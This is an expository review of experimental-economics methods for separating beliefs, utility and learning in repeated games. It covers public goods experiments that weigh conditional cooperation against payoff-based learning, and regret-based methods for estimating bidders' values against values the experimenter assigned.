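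The 0.89 may not measure a belief. The model treats utility as money, so if the sight of $3.80 drew people to Up without much thought, the model would attribute their choice to confidence in Left. Rutström and Wilcox suspect that this happened, and that the scoring rule weakened the attraction by making players consider their opponents. This would also explain why Nyarko and Schotter found so little effect, since no payoff in their game stands out in the same way.

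The best model of beliefs inferred from past play predicted row players' choices significantly better than the players' own stated beliefs did. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that people may not have direct access to the beliefs that guide them, in which case stated beliefs are also only estimates.

### Paying in chances and measuring risk attitudes

Other methods deal with utility. In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) had people bargain over lottery tickets instead of money. Each ticket raised the holder's chance of winning a fixed prize. As they explain in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), a person who maximises expected utility values each extra percentage point of probability equally. Only two amounts of money are possible, so it doesn't matter how her utility curves between them.

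Paying people in lottery tickets makes their utility linear in tickets only if they value each added chance of winning equally and care only about their own prizes. Aguirregabiria and Xie cite a reanalysis of an experiment that paid this way, in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey found that utility still wasn't linear. In Roth and Malouf's experiment, one bargainer could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. Pairs who knew only their own prizes split the tickets almost evenly. When they knew both prizes, the bargainer with the smaller prize got a chance of winning that was on average 35 percentage points higher than the other's.

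An experimenter can also pay in money and measure risk attitudes in a separate task with known odds, where beliefs about an opponent don't affect the player's choices. Suppose she can take $3 for certain or a gamble that pays $8 if she wins and nothing if she loses. If utility equals money, she should switch to the gamble once the chance of winning exceeds 3/8, or 37.5%. Under the dislike explanation, $0, $3 and $8 are worth −3, 3 and 8 to her, so she should switch only once the chance exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. A few such questions could therefore provide good evidence about which explanation is right, provided she values money the same way in both tasks.

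They can't identify the zero point of her utility, though. If we add 3 to each value, the amounts are worth 0, 6 and 11, and she still switches at 6/11. But if δ is 0, three rounds in which she wins nothing leave Top's attraction at 0 instead of −9. With λ at 0.1 and Bottom still at 0, her chance of moving to Bottom is then 50% instead of 71%. Payment in tickets doesn't identify the zero point either, so Xie considers both methods insufficient for learning models, except when players are belief learners.

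### Hiding and showing forgone payoffs

Xie notes that δ would be zero for a player who has no idea what the other action would have paid, because she can't learn from that payoff. An experimenter could use this to find the zero point of utility. If δ is 0, N is 1, and Top pays $0, then the change in Top's attraction, apart from any fading of the old attraction, is the utility of $0. A change of −3 would mean that $0 has a utility of −3.

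The experimenter could then show the forgone payoffs to similar players. After Top pays $0 while Bottom would have paid $3, Top changes by u(0) − δu(3) relative to Bottom. Suppose u(0) is −3 and u(3) is 3. If the change is −4.5, δ is 0.5. If the change is still −3, δ is 0, so the players see the forgone payoff but ignore it. Comparing the two treatments shows whether δ is low because players lack information or because of how they use it.

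To hide the forgone payoffs in this game, the experimenter would have to conceal the matrix as well as the opponent's move, because a player who has seen the matrix knows that Bottom always pays $3. Players might then try actions just to find out their payoffs. They might also guess the missing payoffs, as Ho, Wang and Camerer's results from the centipede game suggest. If a player learns from her guesses, her δ is not 0, and a researcher who assumes it is will get the utilities wrong.

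### Changing only the opponent's payoffs

Some experimental designs can test beliefs without asking participants to state them. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2021), in *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, use sets of games in which one player's payoffs stay the same while the opponent's change. If the first player then behaves differently, her expectations about the opponent must have changed.

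The 2016 version applies this idea to matching pennies data from Goeree and Holt, with 25 people in each role. Column players always earned 80 cents if the two players chose different actions and 40 cents if they chose the same one. The only payoff that varied was what the row player earned when both chose A.

| Row player's payoff when both choose A | Row players choosing B | Column players choosing B |
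|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 52% | 52% |
| $3.20 | 4% | 84% |
| $0.44 | 92% | 20% |

Under the logit formula, a column player's log odds of choosing B are a constant plus a multiple of her belief that the row player will choose B. Both numbers depend on how she values 40 and 80 cents, so they are the same in all three games. Compared with the $0.80 game, her log odds are 1.58 higher in the $3.20 game and 1.47 lower in the $0.44 game. Dividing the second change by the first gives −0.93. The constant and the multiple cancel out, so the changes in her belief must have the same ratio. If her beliefs were correct, that ratio would be 40/(−48), or −0.83. The ratios are close, and the formal tests don't reject correct beliefs.

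Beliefs were less accurate in a coordination game. Students in Frankfurt chose between a safe amount and €15 that they would receive only if enough others also took the risk. Aguirregabiria and Xie found that the students overestimated the chance of success when the game required many others to join in, and underestimated it when a few were enough.

The basic test requires at least three games with the same payoffs for the player under study, or two if her payoffs are symmetric, as in matching pennies. Her choices must respond to the changes in her opponent's payoffs, and she must care only about her own money. The 2016 version also requires random assignment to games, personal differences that are unrelated to the payoffs, and a known distribution for the randomness in choice, such as the logit. A randomly drawn private bonus for one action can replace that last assumption. Recovering the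 beliefs and utilities themselves generally requires two further facts, for example that beliefs are correct in two of the games. The 2021 version gives conditions for doing this person by person, without restricting how people differ.

These methods describe players at one moment, and the coordination experiment withheld feedback between blocks of decisions to prevent learning. In a repeated game, changing the opponent's payoffs would change his play and therefore what the first player earns. If she learns by choice reinforcement, her behaviour would then change even without any beliefs about him.

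### What each measurement settles

For the player who gave up on Top after three empty-handed rounds, the measurements would answer different questions.

| Measurement | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | How likely she says Left is | Whether that belief guides her choices, and whether the question changed them |
| Payment in tickets | The relative value of different payoffs, if she maximises expected utility | Whether earning nothing counts as a failure, and δ |
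| Separate lottery task | How much more she values $3 than $0, relative to $8 | Whether $0 counts as a failure, and δ |
| Hidden, then visible, forgone payoffs | The zero of utility and δ, if hiding them makes δ zero | Whether she guesses hidden payoffs or learns differently without them |
| Changes in the opponent's payoffs only | Whether beliefs are correct across the games | The zero of utility, and how beliefs form over time |

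Some of these methods can be combined. A researcher can use a lottery task to estimate the shape of a subject's utility curve, then use the repeated game to estimate only the curve's zero and unit and the learning parameters. This should require fewer subjects than Xie's joint estimation, which has to estimate the whole curve. The combined approach assumes that people value money the same way in a lottery as in a game. A researcher with enough data can check this by estimating the curve from both.

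## When learning is mistaken for concern for others

Economists have drawn many of their conclusions about human generosity from the repeated public goods game. In a common version, each of four group members receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared project. If player i contributes gᵢ tokens, she earns

πᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

Every token a player contributes pays 0.4 to each member, including her, so it costs her 0.6 and brings the group 1.6. If nobody contributes, each member earns 20, and if everybody contributes everything, each earns 32. If one member keeps all her tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, she earns 44 and they each earn 24. A player who cares only about her own earnings should therefore contribute nothing, whatever she expects the others to do.

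In practice, people contribute about half of their tokens at first and then give less and less. One explanation is that most people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to give if others do and cut back when others give less than they expected. The other is that most people want to earn money but don't realize at first that contributing loses them money, so their contributions fall as they learn.

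### How fairness and slow learning produce the same decline

Suppose a conditional cooperator's utility is her earnings minus (w/2)(g − ḡ)², where g is her contribution, ḡ is the average she expects from the others, and w is the weight she puts on fairness. Giving one token less always raises her earnings by 0.6, but each further token of shortfall bothers her more than the last, so she gives 0.6/w tokens less than she expects from the others. If everyone is like her and expects the others to repeat their last contributions, giving falls by 0.6/w tokens every round.

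A player who doesn't care about the others but is slowly learning what earns her the most also gives less each round. The last token she gave reduced her earnings by 0.6 tokens, so she lowers her next contribution by 0.6s, where s is her learning rate. If she and the player who cares about fairness both start at 8 tokens, and w and s are both 1, both give 7.4 in the second round, 6.8 in the third and 2.6 in the tenth. If w is 2 and s is 0.5, both contributions fall by 0.3 a round. A fairness weight of w always produces the same decline as a learning rate of 1/w, so strong concern for fairness looks the same as slow learning.

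Changing the return on contributions doesn't help tell the conditional cooperator from the learner. If each token pays 0.8 instead of 0.4, giving it costs 0.2 instead of 0.6, and both players' contributions fall a third as fast. Moving both players to a new group would help. Suppose they have come down to 5 tokens and learn that their new groupmates usually give 15. With w and s at 1, the conditional cooperator now gives 14.4 and the learner gives 4.4.

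Even this test would misclassify someone who mistakenly thinks she earns most by giving about as much as the others. She would also raise her contributions to match the new group's, but to earn more money. To recognise her, a researcher has to find out how she thinks the payoffs work, or watch her play when nobody else can benefit.

### Restarts and measured preferences

In 1988, Andreoni reported early evidence against learning as the explanation for declining cooperation. When he restarted the game, people began cooperating again, although anyone who had learned that giving loses money should still have known it. In 1995 he attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness", according to Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. But the restart is also a little puzzling for the fairness explanation, because disappointed cooperators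 need some reason to become hopeful again. A learner who sees the restart as a new situation may discard what she has learned, much as self-tuning EWA does after a surprise.

Fischbacher and Gächter tried to measure preferences separately. Each of their 140 students in Zurich filled in a table stating how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A random draw made one member's table count for real money, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. The students also played ten ordinary rounds in groups that changed every round, and stated what they expected the others to give. In half the sessions, they did these two tasks in the opposite order. Every student had to answer ten control questions correctly before beginning.

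According to the tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 12% matched the others up to a point and then gave less, and 10% fitted no category. On average, people were willing to give about 1 token plus 0.425 for every token they expected from the others. If everyone followed this average table and expected the others to give what they gave in the previous round, contributions would drop from 8 tokens to 4.4 and then to 2.8.

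The real decline was slower, partly because beliefs moved slowly. A student's new expectation was roughly 57% her old one and 42% what the others had just given. Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds with beliefs that changed this way. When the simulated players gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed near 8. When the players used the students' actual tables, contributions fell about as fast as in the experiment. Giving everyone the same average table made little difference until the last few rounds, so the decline didn't depend on free riders in the group.

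This is good evidence that imperfect matching could cause the decline, but weaker evidence that it did. If the tables predicted behaviour perfectly, one extra token in a student's table would go with one extra token in the game. The actual figure was 0.24, or 0.44 without the students who fitted no category, and stated beliefs also had a large separate effect. The successful simulation used these weights, which were estimated from the same ten rounds it was meant to explain. The regressions also left out past earnings, so the analysis couldn't show whether students were learning from them too.

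### Hiding the other players

In 2013 Burton-Chellew and West ran the game with people who didn't know they were playing it. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. The 236 participants played several 20-round games in groups of four that changed every round, and each person had 40 coins to spend per round. In one condition, participants were told only that a "black box" would turn the coins they put in into a payout, using a mathematical function with a random component. The payouts came from a public goods game with other people in the session. In the other conditions, players knew the rules and saw what their groupmates contributed, and some also saw what their groupmates earned.

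Contributions followed nearly the same path whether or not people knew about the game. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) summarises this path as a fall from 40–50% to about 15%. By the last round most people gave nothing, while about 4% still gave everything.

The people with the black box can't have been trying to be fair, so learning is enough to produce the usual decline. Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that the similarity doesn't prove informed players were learning too. Someone who doesn't know what the box does may well start near the middle, while an informed player may start there because she hopes others will cooperate.

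In some of the games, players got back 1.6 tokens for each token they contributed, so selfish and generous players alike should have contributed everything. Many people held back at first, however, and raised their contributions only moderately. Burton-Chellew and West think social preferences can't easily explain this, but a strong dislike of giving more than others might. With the utility function above, the conditional cooperator would give 0.6/w tokens more than she expected from the others, so contributions would start low and rise slowly.

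In 2015, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West fitted learning rules to the individual choices. The rule that best explained the choices was one in which players try to raise their own income, and any concern for groupmates' earnings seemed more hostile than kind. Players who saw only their groupmates' contributions responded to them somewhat, but players who also saw their groupmates' earnings did not. Anyone who understands the payoff formula can calculate those earnings, so seeing them shouldn't have mattered.

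Nax and colleagues found that when earnings fell, people with the black box were 12% more likely to change their contributions. They also tended to keep raising or lowering their contributions if doing so had increased their earnings, and to reverse if it hadn't. Players with full information showed the same habits. That fits the learning explanation, but a player's earnings also fall when her groupmates give less, which is when a conditional cooperator would cut back.

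### How easily people can learn from their earnings

If people learn from their own earnings, they should learn slowly when those earnings depend mostly on what others do. Burton-Chellew and West tested this in black boxes with different group sizes and returns. In the version shown here, the groupmates were computers that gave random amounts between 0 and 20 coins. The third column gives the correlation, calculated from the payoff formula, between a player's contribution and her earnings if she also chooses at random.

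| Group size | Return per coin | Correlation | Average final contribution, 16 rounds | Average final contribution, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.73 | 4.7 | not run |
| 12 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.17 | 9.4 | 6.2 |

In the two harder versions, people were still putting in about half their coins after 16 rounds, as though they had learned nothing. Those who played 40 rounds ended up putting in considerably less. A researcher who ran only the short game with people who knew the rules might well have called their behavior stable cooperation.

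*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021) found the same pattern in 237 published games, where giving fell more slowly in larger groups and at higher returns. The effect of higher returns is weak evidence for learning, since a concern for fairness would produce it too. The effect of group size is more informative because group size doesn't change what a token costs the giver. But a token helps more people in a larger group, which some players may care about.

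### Separating earnings from other people's choices

Most experiments show players both their own earnings and what the others gave. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated these two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 students in Switzerland. They used Fischbacher and Gächter's instructions and payoffs but kept groups together for nine rounds.

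| What players saw after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Their own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 |

The average for the 237 published games is 2.4 points a round. The most telling comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Giving fell 1.5 points a round faster when the screen showed earnings as well as contributions, even though a player who understands the formula can work out her earnings from the contributions. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, also found that people in a competitive setting cooperated less in the long run if they had more information about their own payoffs.

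Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, which seems too strong. Giving fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw contributions than in groups that saw nothing. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 points slower to 2.17 points faster, so the true effect could be zero or account for most of a typical decline. Besides teaching people the payoffs, seeing earnings may draw their attention to money and away from fairness.

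A second test makes the learning explanation more convincing. Before and after the main game, people played one round with computers that they knew would choose at random. No other participant could gain from their contributions, but 82% contributed something the first time, and the average contribution was 41% of their tokens. The second time, the averages were between 27% and 35%, depending on the feedback people had seen in between, and they fell most among people who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with other people doesn't explain this drop well, because everyone was playing with computers in both rounds.

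Giving to computers is also hard to interpret, because people may be kind to a computer out of habit. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* describes an experiment in which people shared and donated less on their second visit to a laboratory. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people bring generous habits from everyday life and unlearn them when nobody praises or blames them. If so, the early giving would come from habit rather than from a misunderstanding of the payoffs or a settled concern for the other players.

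### Whether the players understood the game

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should base her contribution on what the others give. The right answer is no, but 72% said "yes" or "sometimes". The shares who said "yes" (53%) and "no" (25%) are very close to the shares of conditional cooperators (55%) and free riders (23%) that Fischbacher and Gächter found. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suspect that the types really measure how well people understand the game. The match could be a coincidence, since different people answered the two sets of questions. But a person who believes that she earns more by matching the others' contributions would fill in the table just as a conditional cooperator does.

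In 2024 Wang and colleagues disputed an earlier study of confusion by Burton-Chellew and others. Wang's team made people pass a quiz before playing and reported that only 2.5% and 4% misunderstood the game in their two experiments. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024) that 74% of the people in the second experiment still got the earlier study's question wrong after passing the quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström objected in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024) that Wang's team had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback, so they couldn't show that better instruction had reduced confusion.

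The question may exaggerate misunderstanding because it is rather abstract. Someone could know that every token costs her 0.6 and still think the question is about sensible strategy. Asking people whether they understood is probably a worse measure. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% said they hadn't fully understood the task. Only 3% of Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants answered "do not know", so nearly everyone who was wrong gave a definite answer.

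Researchers also disagree about whether the willingness to match others is stable. Fischbacher and Gächter found no difference between tables that students filled in before the ten rounds and those filled in after. Burton-Chellew and Guérin, however, cite *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) as finding that this willingness decreases with experience. If it does, a table filled in at the start of a session measures a willingness that changes during the session.

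Studies in which people decide only once rule out learning from feedback. In 2026 researchers reported results from a two-player game in which 101,123 people in 125 countries each chose once whether to cooperate with a stranger. About two thirds cooperated. People underestimated how willing others were to cooperate, and correcting this belief made them more cooperative. Conditional cooperators should respond this way, but so should people who mistakenly think they will earn more by cooperating when the other person cooperates.

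### Estimating fairness and learning together

Cooper and Stockman (2002), in *Fairness and learning*, tested both explanations in a step-level public goods game, in which the group receives the good only if contributions reach a threshold. Neither fairness nor learning alone adequately explained the choices, and a model combining them fitted significantly better.

Arifovic and Ledyard (2012), in *Individual evolutionary learning, other-regarding preferences, and the voluntary contributions mechanism*, modelled players who differ in how much they care about others and who gradually drop contributions that would have served them badly. The model accounts for five regular findings about public goods games, including Andreoni's restart effect. Concern for others gives some players a reason to contribute, and learning changes their behaviour over time.

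Boosey (2013) extended this approach to players arranged in a circle, where each person benefits only from her own and her neighbours' contributions. The model allows for free riding, conditional cooperation and unconditional giving, and many subjects switched between them. Someone who looks like a free rider in one part of the session may therefore look like a cooperator in another, without any change in her preferences.

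Learning can also change how selfish people appear in other games. In *Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?*, players received large and very unequal sums before playing an ultimatum game. They seemed concerned with fairness at first but less so later. The estimated learning model suggests that rich players became more selfish partly by considering what their best responses would have earned, while poor players learned only from their own experience and came to tolerate this selfishness. In EWA terms, the rich behaved as if they had a higher δ. A researcher who assumed that both groups learned the same way might mistake part of this difference in learning for a difference in concern for fairness.

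A model that estimates learning and concern for others together can still mistake one for the other. *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (2015) predicted choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma better after adding a bonus for successful cooperation to its learning rule. The bonus is equivalent to valuing mutual cooperation beyond the money it earns. But a parameter that makes an action more attractive could represent either a preference or a habit. If the researcher also treats everyone as alike, lasting differences in generosity between people can look like a tendency to repeat past choices.

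Learning models can predict cooperation without showing whether people cooperate out of concern for others. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used a simple learning model to predict cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas that continue for an uncertain number of rounds. In their model, experience from earlier games affects only a person's first move in the next game, and her later choices depend on what happened in the previous round. It predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as more complicated models did. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016) predicts each choice from the game's features and the history of play, without using utility.

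Selfish people can also have good reason to cooperate in games like these, because the other player may punish them later for defecting. *Facing the Grim Truth* removes most other motives by having people play against a robot that cooperates until they defect and then always defects. With the payoffs used there, a player who wants to earn the most should cooperate whenever the chance of another round is above 50%. Someone who does so may look considerate, even though the robot has no welfare to care about.

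### What contributions show about one person

If someone gives 10 tokens in the first round and none in the tenth, we can't conclude that she is selfish and needed time to work out the game. Fischbacher and Gächter find that everyone eventually behaves like a free rider, although only a minority set out to maximise their income. She may be a disappointed cooperator, in which case we would be wrong to discard the early rounds as "learning" and treat the last one as her true preference. But we would also be wrong to treat her first contribution as generosity if she made it because she thought it would pay.

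Subtracting what people give to computers from what they give to people doesn't measure concern for others either. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants gave the computers 41% at first and then about 47–49% in their first round with people, which would put concern for others at 6–8 percentage points. But they gave 19–34% in their last round with people and 27–35% to the computers just afterwards, so the same calculation would suggest that they cared less about people than about computers.

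Many people probably do care somewhat about others in these games, since models with both motives fit better than models with either one alone. There is much weaker evidence about how much any particular person cares. In Fischbacher and Gächter's data, how steeply a student's contribution table rose with others' contributions had a correlation of only 0.39 with how steeply her actual giving rose with her beliefs about what others would give. We could be more confident about someone who can explain that each token she contributes costs her 0.6, gives to people anyway, and gives nothing to a computer. Even then, her contributions would show only that she is willing to give to those groupmates at that cost, and she may stop giving once they do.

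## Tests in which the true values were known

Researchers can't check an estimate of how much the players in a public goods game care about each other, because nobody knows the true value. They can test their methods on a simpler value that an experimenter assigns to each player, such as the money she gets for every item she wins. This allows the same check as a simulation, but with the choices of real people. After the player has played many rounds, the researcher estimates the value from her choices as if it were unknown, and compares the estimate with the assigned number.

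The assigned value is still a monetary payoff. If a bidder enjoys winning, an item may be worth more to her than the experimenter pays for it, and a method that detects this will seem inaccurate. The task is also easier than Xie's because usually only one number is unknown. The researcher treats all the other payoffs as known utilities, which fixes the unit and zero of the utility scale in advance.

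### Assuming that players have little regret

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) estimates bidders' values by assuming only that they learn well enough to have little regret. Regret is the shortfall between what a player earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned. Economists who estimate values from bids usually assume equilibrium, in which every bidder is already responding to the others as well as she can, but this is a strange assumption about people who are still learning. Players in equilibrium have no regret on average, and neither do many players whose bids never settle into equilibrium. The researcher doesn't need to know which learning rule anyone uses.

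Their application is search advertising, where advertisers bid for positions on a results page and pay when someone clicks. Suppose an advertiser's bids over some period brought her 10 clicks for $20. A higher fixed bid would have brought 15 clicks for $40, so the five extra clicks would have cost $4 each. If she valued a click at more than $4, she would regret not bidding higher. A lower fixed bid would have brought 6 clicks for $10, saving $2.50 for each click she gave up. If she valued a click at less than $2.50, she would regret not bidding lower. If she has no regret, her value therefore lies between $2.50 and $4. If we allow $2 of regret, it lies between $2 and $4.40.

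In general, a value v is consistent with regret of at most ε if, for every alternative bid b′,

v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

where ΔP(b′) is the number of extra clicks that b′ would have brought and ΔC(b′) is the extra cost. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs (v, ε) that pass this test the rationalizable set. Each level of regret gives a range of values, and the range widens as the allowed regret increases. Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret, and the researcher has to raise ε until one is. For a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues take the value that makes regret smallest as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

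Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to a week of data from nine accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose owners changed their bids often and probably used software to do it. Advertisers typically bid about 60% of their estimated value. In each account, nearly 30% of the listings had almost no regret. Regret in the rest was spread fairly evenly up to 40% of the best possible earnings from a fixed bid, which the researchers took as a sign that the advertisers were still learning. But Microsoft doesn't know what a click is worth to its advertisers, so these data can't show whether the 60% is right.

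Low regret is a weak requirement, but some learners fail it. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a rule called exponential weights, which is EWA with δ and φ set to 1 and ρ set to 0. With a suitable learning rate, its average regret over n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n), where k is the number of actions and h is the highest possible payoff. For two actions, payoffs of up to 10 and 200 rounds, this bound is 1.2 points per round. A player who always takes the action with the best record so far, as in fictitious play without randomness, has no such guarantee. If each action pays only when she is using the other one, she earns nothing, although sticking to either action would have paid half the time.

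### A game with one missing payoff

In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2018) tested the idea on the twelve games that Selten and Chmura ran in Bonn. They illustrate it with one session of Game 1. The table gives the row player's payoffs, with one replaced by x, and how often each outcome occurred.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | x (7% of rounds) | 0 (4%) |
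| **Down** | 9 (61%) | 10 (28%) |

An economist who assumes equilibrium reasons that Up and Down must pay the row player the same on average, because she uses both. The column player chose Left 68% of the time, so Down paid an average of 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32 and Up paid 0.68x. Setting these equal gives x = 13.7.

The minimum-regret method calculates regret for each possible x. If x were 13, the row player would have earned 0.07 × 13 + 0.61 × 9 + 0.28 × 10 = 9.20 points a round. She would have earned 9.32 by always playing Down, so her regret would be 0.12. No other whole number gives a lower regret, so the estimate is 13.

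| Possible x | Regret per round | Weight, exp(−3 × regret) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 13 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.47 | 0.01 |

Regret rises slowly below 13 and very quickly above 14. If x were really 10, the row player would have lost a little by playing Up now and then. If it were 16, she would have lost a lot by playing Up so rarely. Since people make small mistakes more often than big ones, the true value is more likely to be well below 13 than well above it. The quantal-regret method takes this into account by averaging all the possible values, giving less weight to those with more regret:

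x̂ = Σ x·exp(−η·regret(x)) / Σ exp(−η·regret(x))

The regret weight η sets how quickly a value loses credibility as its regret increases. (Nisan and Noti call it λ, but it is different from the λ that turns attractions into choices.) With η = 3 and x any whole number from 0 to 100, the estimate is about 10.2, compared with a true payoff of 10.

The example makes the method look better than it is. Suppose we know that x is 10 and instead estimate the payoff from playing Up against Right, which is truly 0. From the same frequencies, minimum regret gives 7 or 8 and quantal regret gives about 5, which is closer but still a poor estimate.

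Nisan and Noti hid each of the eight payoffs in turn in all 108 sessions. The root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily, was 3.41 points for the equilibrium method, 3.25 for minimum regret and 2.29 for quantal regret. The estimates were within 3 points of the true value 69%, 75% and 82% of the time. The small difference between minimum regret and equilibrium is due to rounding, because the two methods give the same answer in games of this size when estimates are not rounded to whole numbers. These figures are based on the average behaviour of the eight people in each session. When Nisan and Noti estimated payoffs from each person's choices separately, the errors rose to 4.72, 3.40 and 2.95.

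### The researcher's own choices

Quantal regret requires the researcher to choose η and a range of possible values. Nisan and Noti suggest setting η so that a value becomes e times (about 2.7 times) less credible when its regret increases by roughly 3% of a typical payoff. In the example, an η of 1 would give an estimate of 8.9, and an η of 10 would give 12.3. If η is zero, the method ignores the data and returns the middle of the range, and if η is very high, it becomes the same as minimum regret.

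The overall results don't seem to depend on a lucky choice of η. The error was lowest at 3.3, close to the 3 that the rule of thumb suggested, but quantal regret beat the other methods over a wide range of values. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, also learned η for each game from the other eleven games. The learned values averaged 2.64, and quantal regret's ranking against the other methods didn't change.

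The range is more questionable. In the main test, it ran from 0 to 22, the lowest and highest payoffs in the twelve games, which a researcher in the field would rarely know. In the example, the upper limit hardly matters because regret rises so steeply on that side, but the lower limit does. A researcher might reasonably rule out any x below 9, because Down would always pay more than Up at those values and it would be odd to play Up at all. Doing so raises the estimate from 10.2 to 11.9, while allowing x to be negative without limit lowers it to 9.4. Where the regret curve is flat, the choices contain little information about x, so the estimate depends more on the range. Nisan and Noti still got good results with much wider ranges, although a higher η then worked better.

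More rounds don't fix this, because the formula uses average regret per round. A player who repeated the same behaviour for 20,000 rounds instead of 200 would get exactly the same estimate. The range therefore always influences a quantal regret estimate, whereas with a likelihood, enough data would outweigh the researcher's starting assumptions. Nisan and Noti can justify the formula as a Bayesian average only with an extra assumption that they admit isn't a realistic model of the world.

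When the data are more informative, pulling the estimate towards the middle can make it less accurate. In the six constant-sum games, Nisan and Noti could estimate each payoff from both players' behaviour. This reduced the error of minimum regret to 1.66, compared with 1.94 for quantal regret and 2.35 for equilibrium.

### Bidders with assigned values

The same two researchers had also run an experiment that resembled the Bing auctions. In each of 24 sessions, five people competed for five advertising positions in an auction held every second for 25 minutes, and could change their bids at any time. The researchers randomly gave each person a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. Half of the sessions used the generalised second-price (GSP) rule common among search engines, under which an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept her position. The others used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves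 (VCG) rule, which sets prices so that bidders always do best by bidding their true value.

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used these data for the first test of minimum regret against known values. In the VCG auctions, the method's error was 23.37% of the true value, compared with 23.38% when each player's average bid was used as the estimate. In the GSP auctions, its error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods, and only the larger difference was statistically significant. Minimum regret therefore did at least as well as the equilibrium methods while relying on a weaker assumption. The equilibrium assumption was also hard to defend because players changed their bids more and more often as the session went on.

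All the methods did badly on people with low values. Players assigned a value of 45 coins earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have brought them, but those assigned 21 fell short by more than half. The low-value players bid too much, and in the GSP auctions the minimum-regret estimate of their value was 137% of the true one, or about 29 coins. Values were assigned at random, so differences in personality or skill can't explain this. Nisan and Noti suspect that people who keep losing become frustrated and try to win anyway. If they enjoy winning, 29 coins might be closer to their utility than 21 is.

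These players' regret remained high to the end of the session, which also weakens the interpretation of the Bing data. A bidder with high regret may just value clicks less than her competitors do, rather than still be learning.

When Nisan and Noti applied quantal regret to the same auctions, with possible values from 1 to 60 coins, it clearly beat the older methods.

| Method | VCG: error in coins | VCG: within 6 coins | GSP: error in coins | GSP: within 6 coins |
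|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.46 | 62% | 9.73 and 9.87 | 48% and 42% |
| Minimum regret | 6.26 | 63% | 8.02 | 57% |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 82% | 5.09 | 82% |

The middle of the range was 30.5 coins, close to the true average of 33. Guessing 30.5 for everybody, without using the bids, would have given an error of 8.8 coins, smaller than the error of either equilibrium method in the GSP auctions. Some of quantal regret's advantage therefore probably comes from pulling estimates towards this middle value. But its errors are far below 8.8 coins, so its estimates must also reflect a good deal of information from the bids.

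Players' learning made their values harder to estimate. When Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each session, the average error of quantal regret fell from 3.42 to 2.63 coins in the VCG auctions and from 3.85 to 3.23 in the GSP auctions. In half of the sessions, players also had to work out their own value from their earnings. Errors tended to be larger in those sessions, significantly so for quantal regret under the GSP rule.

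### Modelling people's typical mistakes

Noti's 2021 paper reanalysed the Bonn games using four theories, each of which assumes a particular kind of imperfect play. In quantal-response equilibrium, players follow the logit formula and allow for each other's mistakes. In action-sampling equilibrium, each player responds to a small sample of her opponents' past moves, and in payoff-sampling equilibrium she compares small samples of her own payoffs from each action. In impulse-balance equilibrium, players are drawn towards whichever action would have paid more, and losses count double.

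The logit version shows how such a theory can help. In the session above, the row player chose Up 11% of the time, so the log odds of Up were ln(0.11/0.89), or −2.09. With λ at 1.05, Up must have been worth 1.99 points (2.09/1.05) less than Down's 9.32, or 7.33. Dividing 7.33 by 0.68 gives an x of 10.8. For the payoff whose true value was 0, the same calculation gives 1.7, much closer than quantal regret's 5. Under the equilibrium method, every choice of Up counts as evidence that Up paid well, whereas the logit allows for some of those choices being mistakes.

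| Method | Root mean square error | Average error | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
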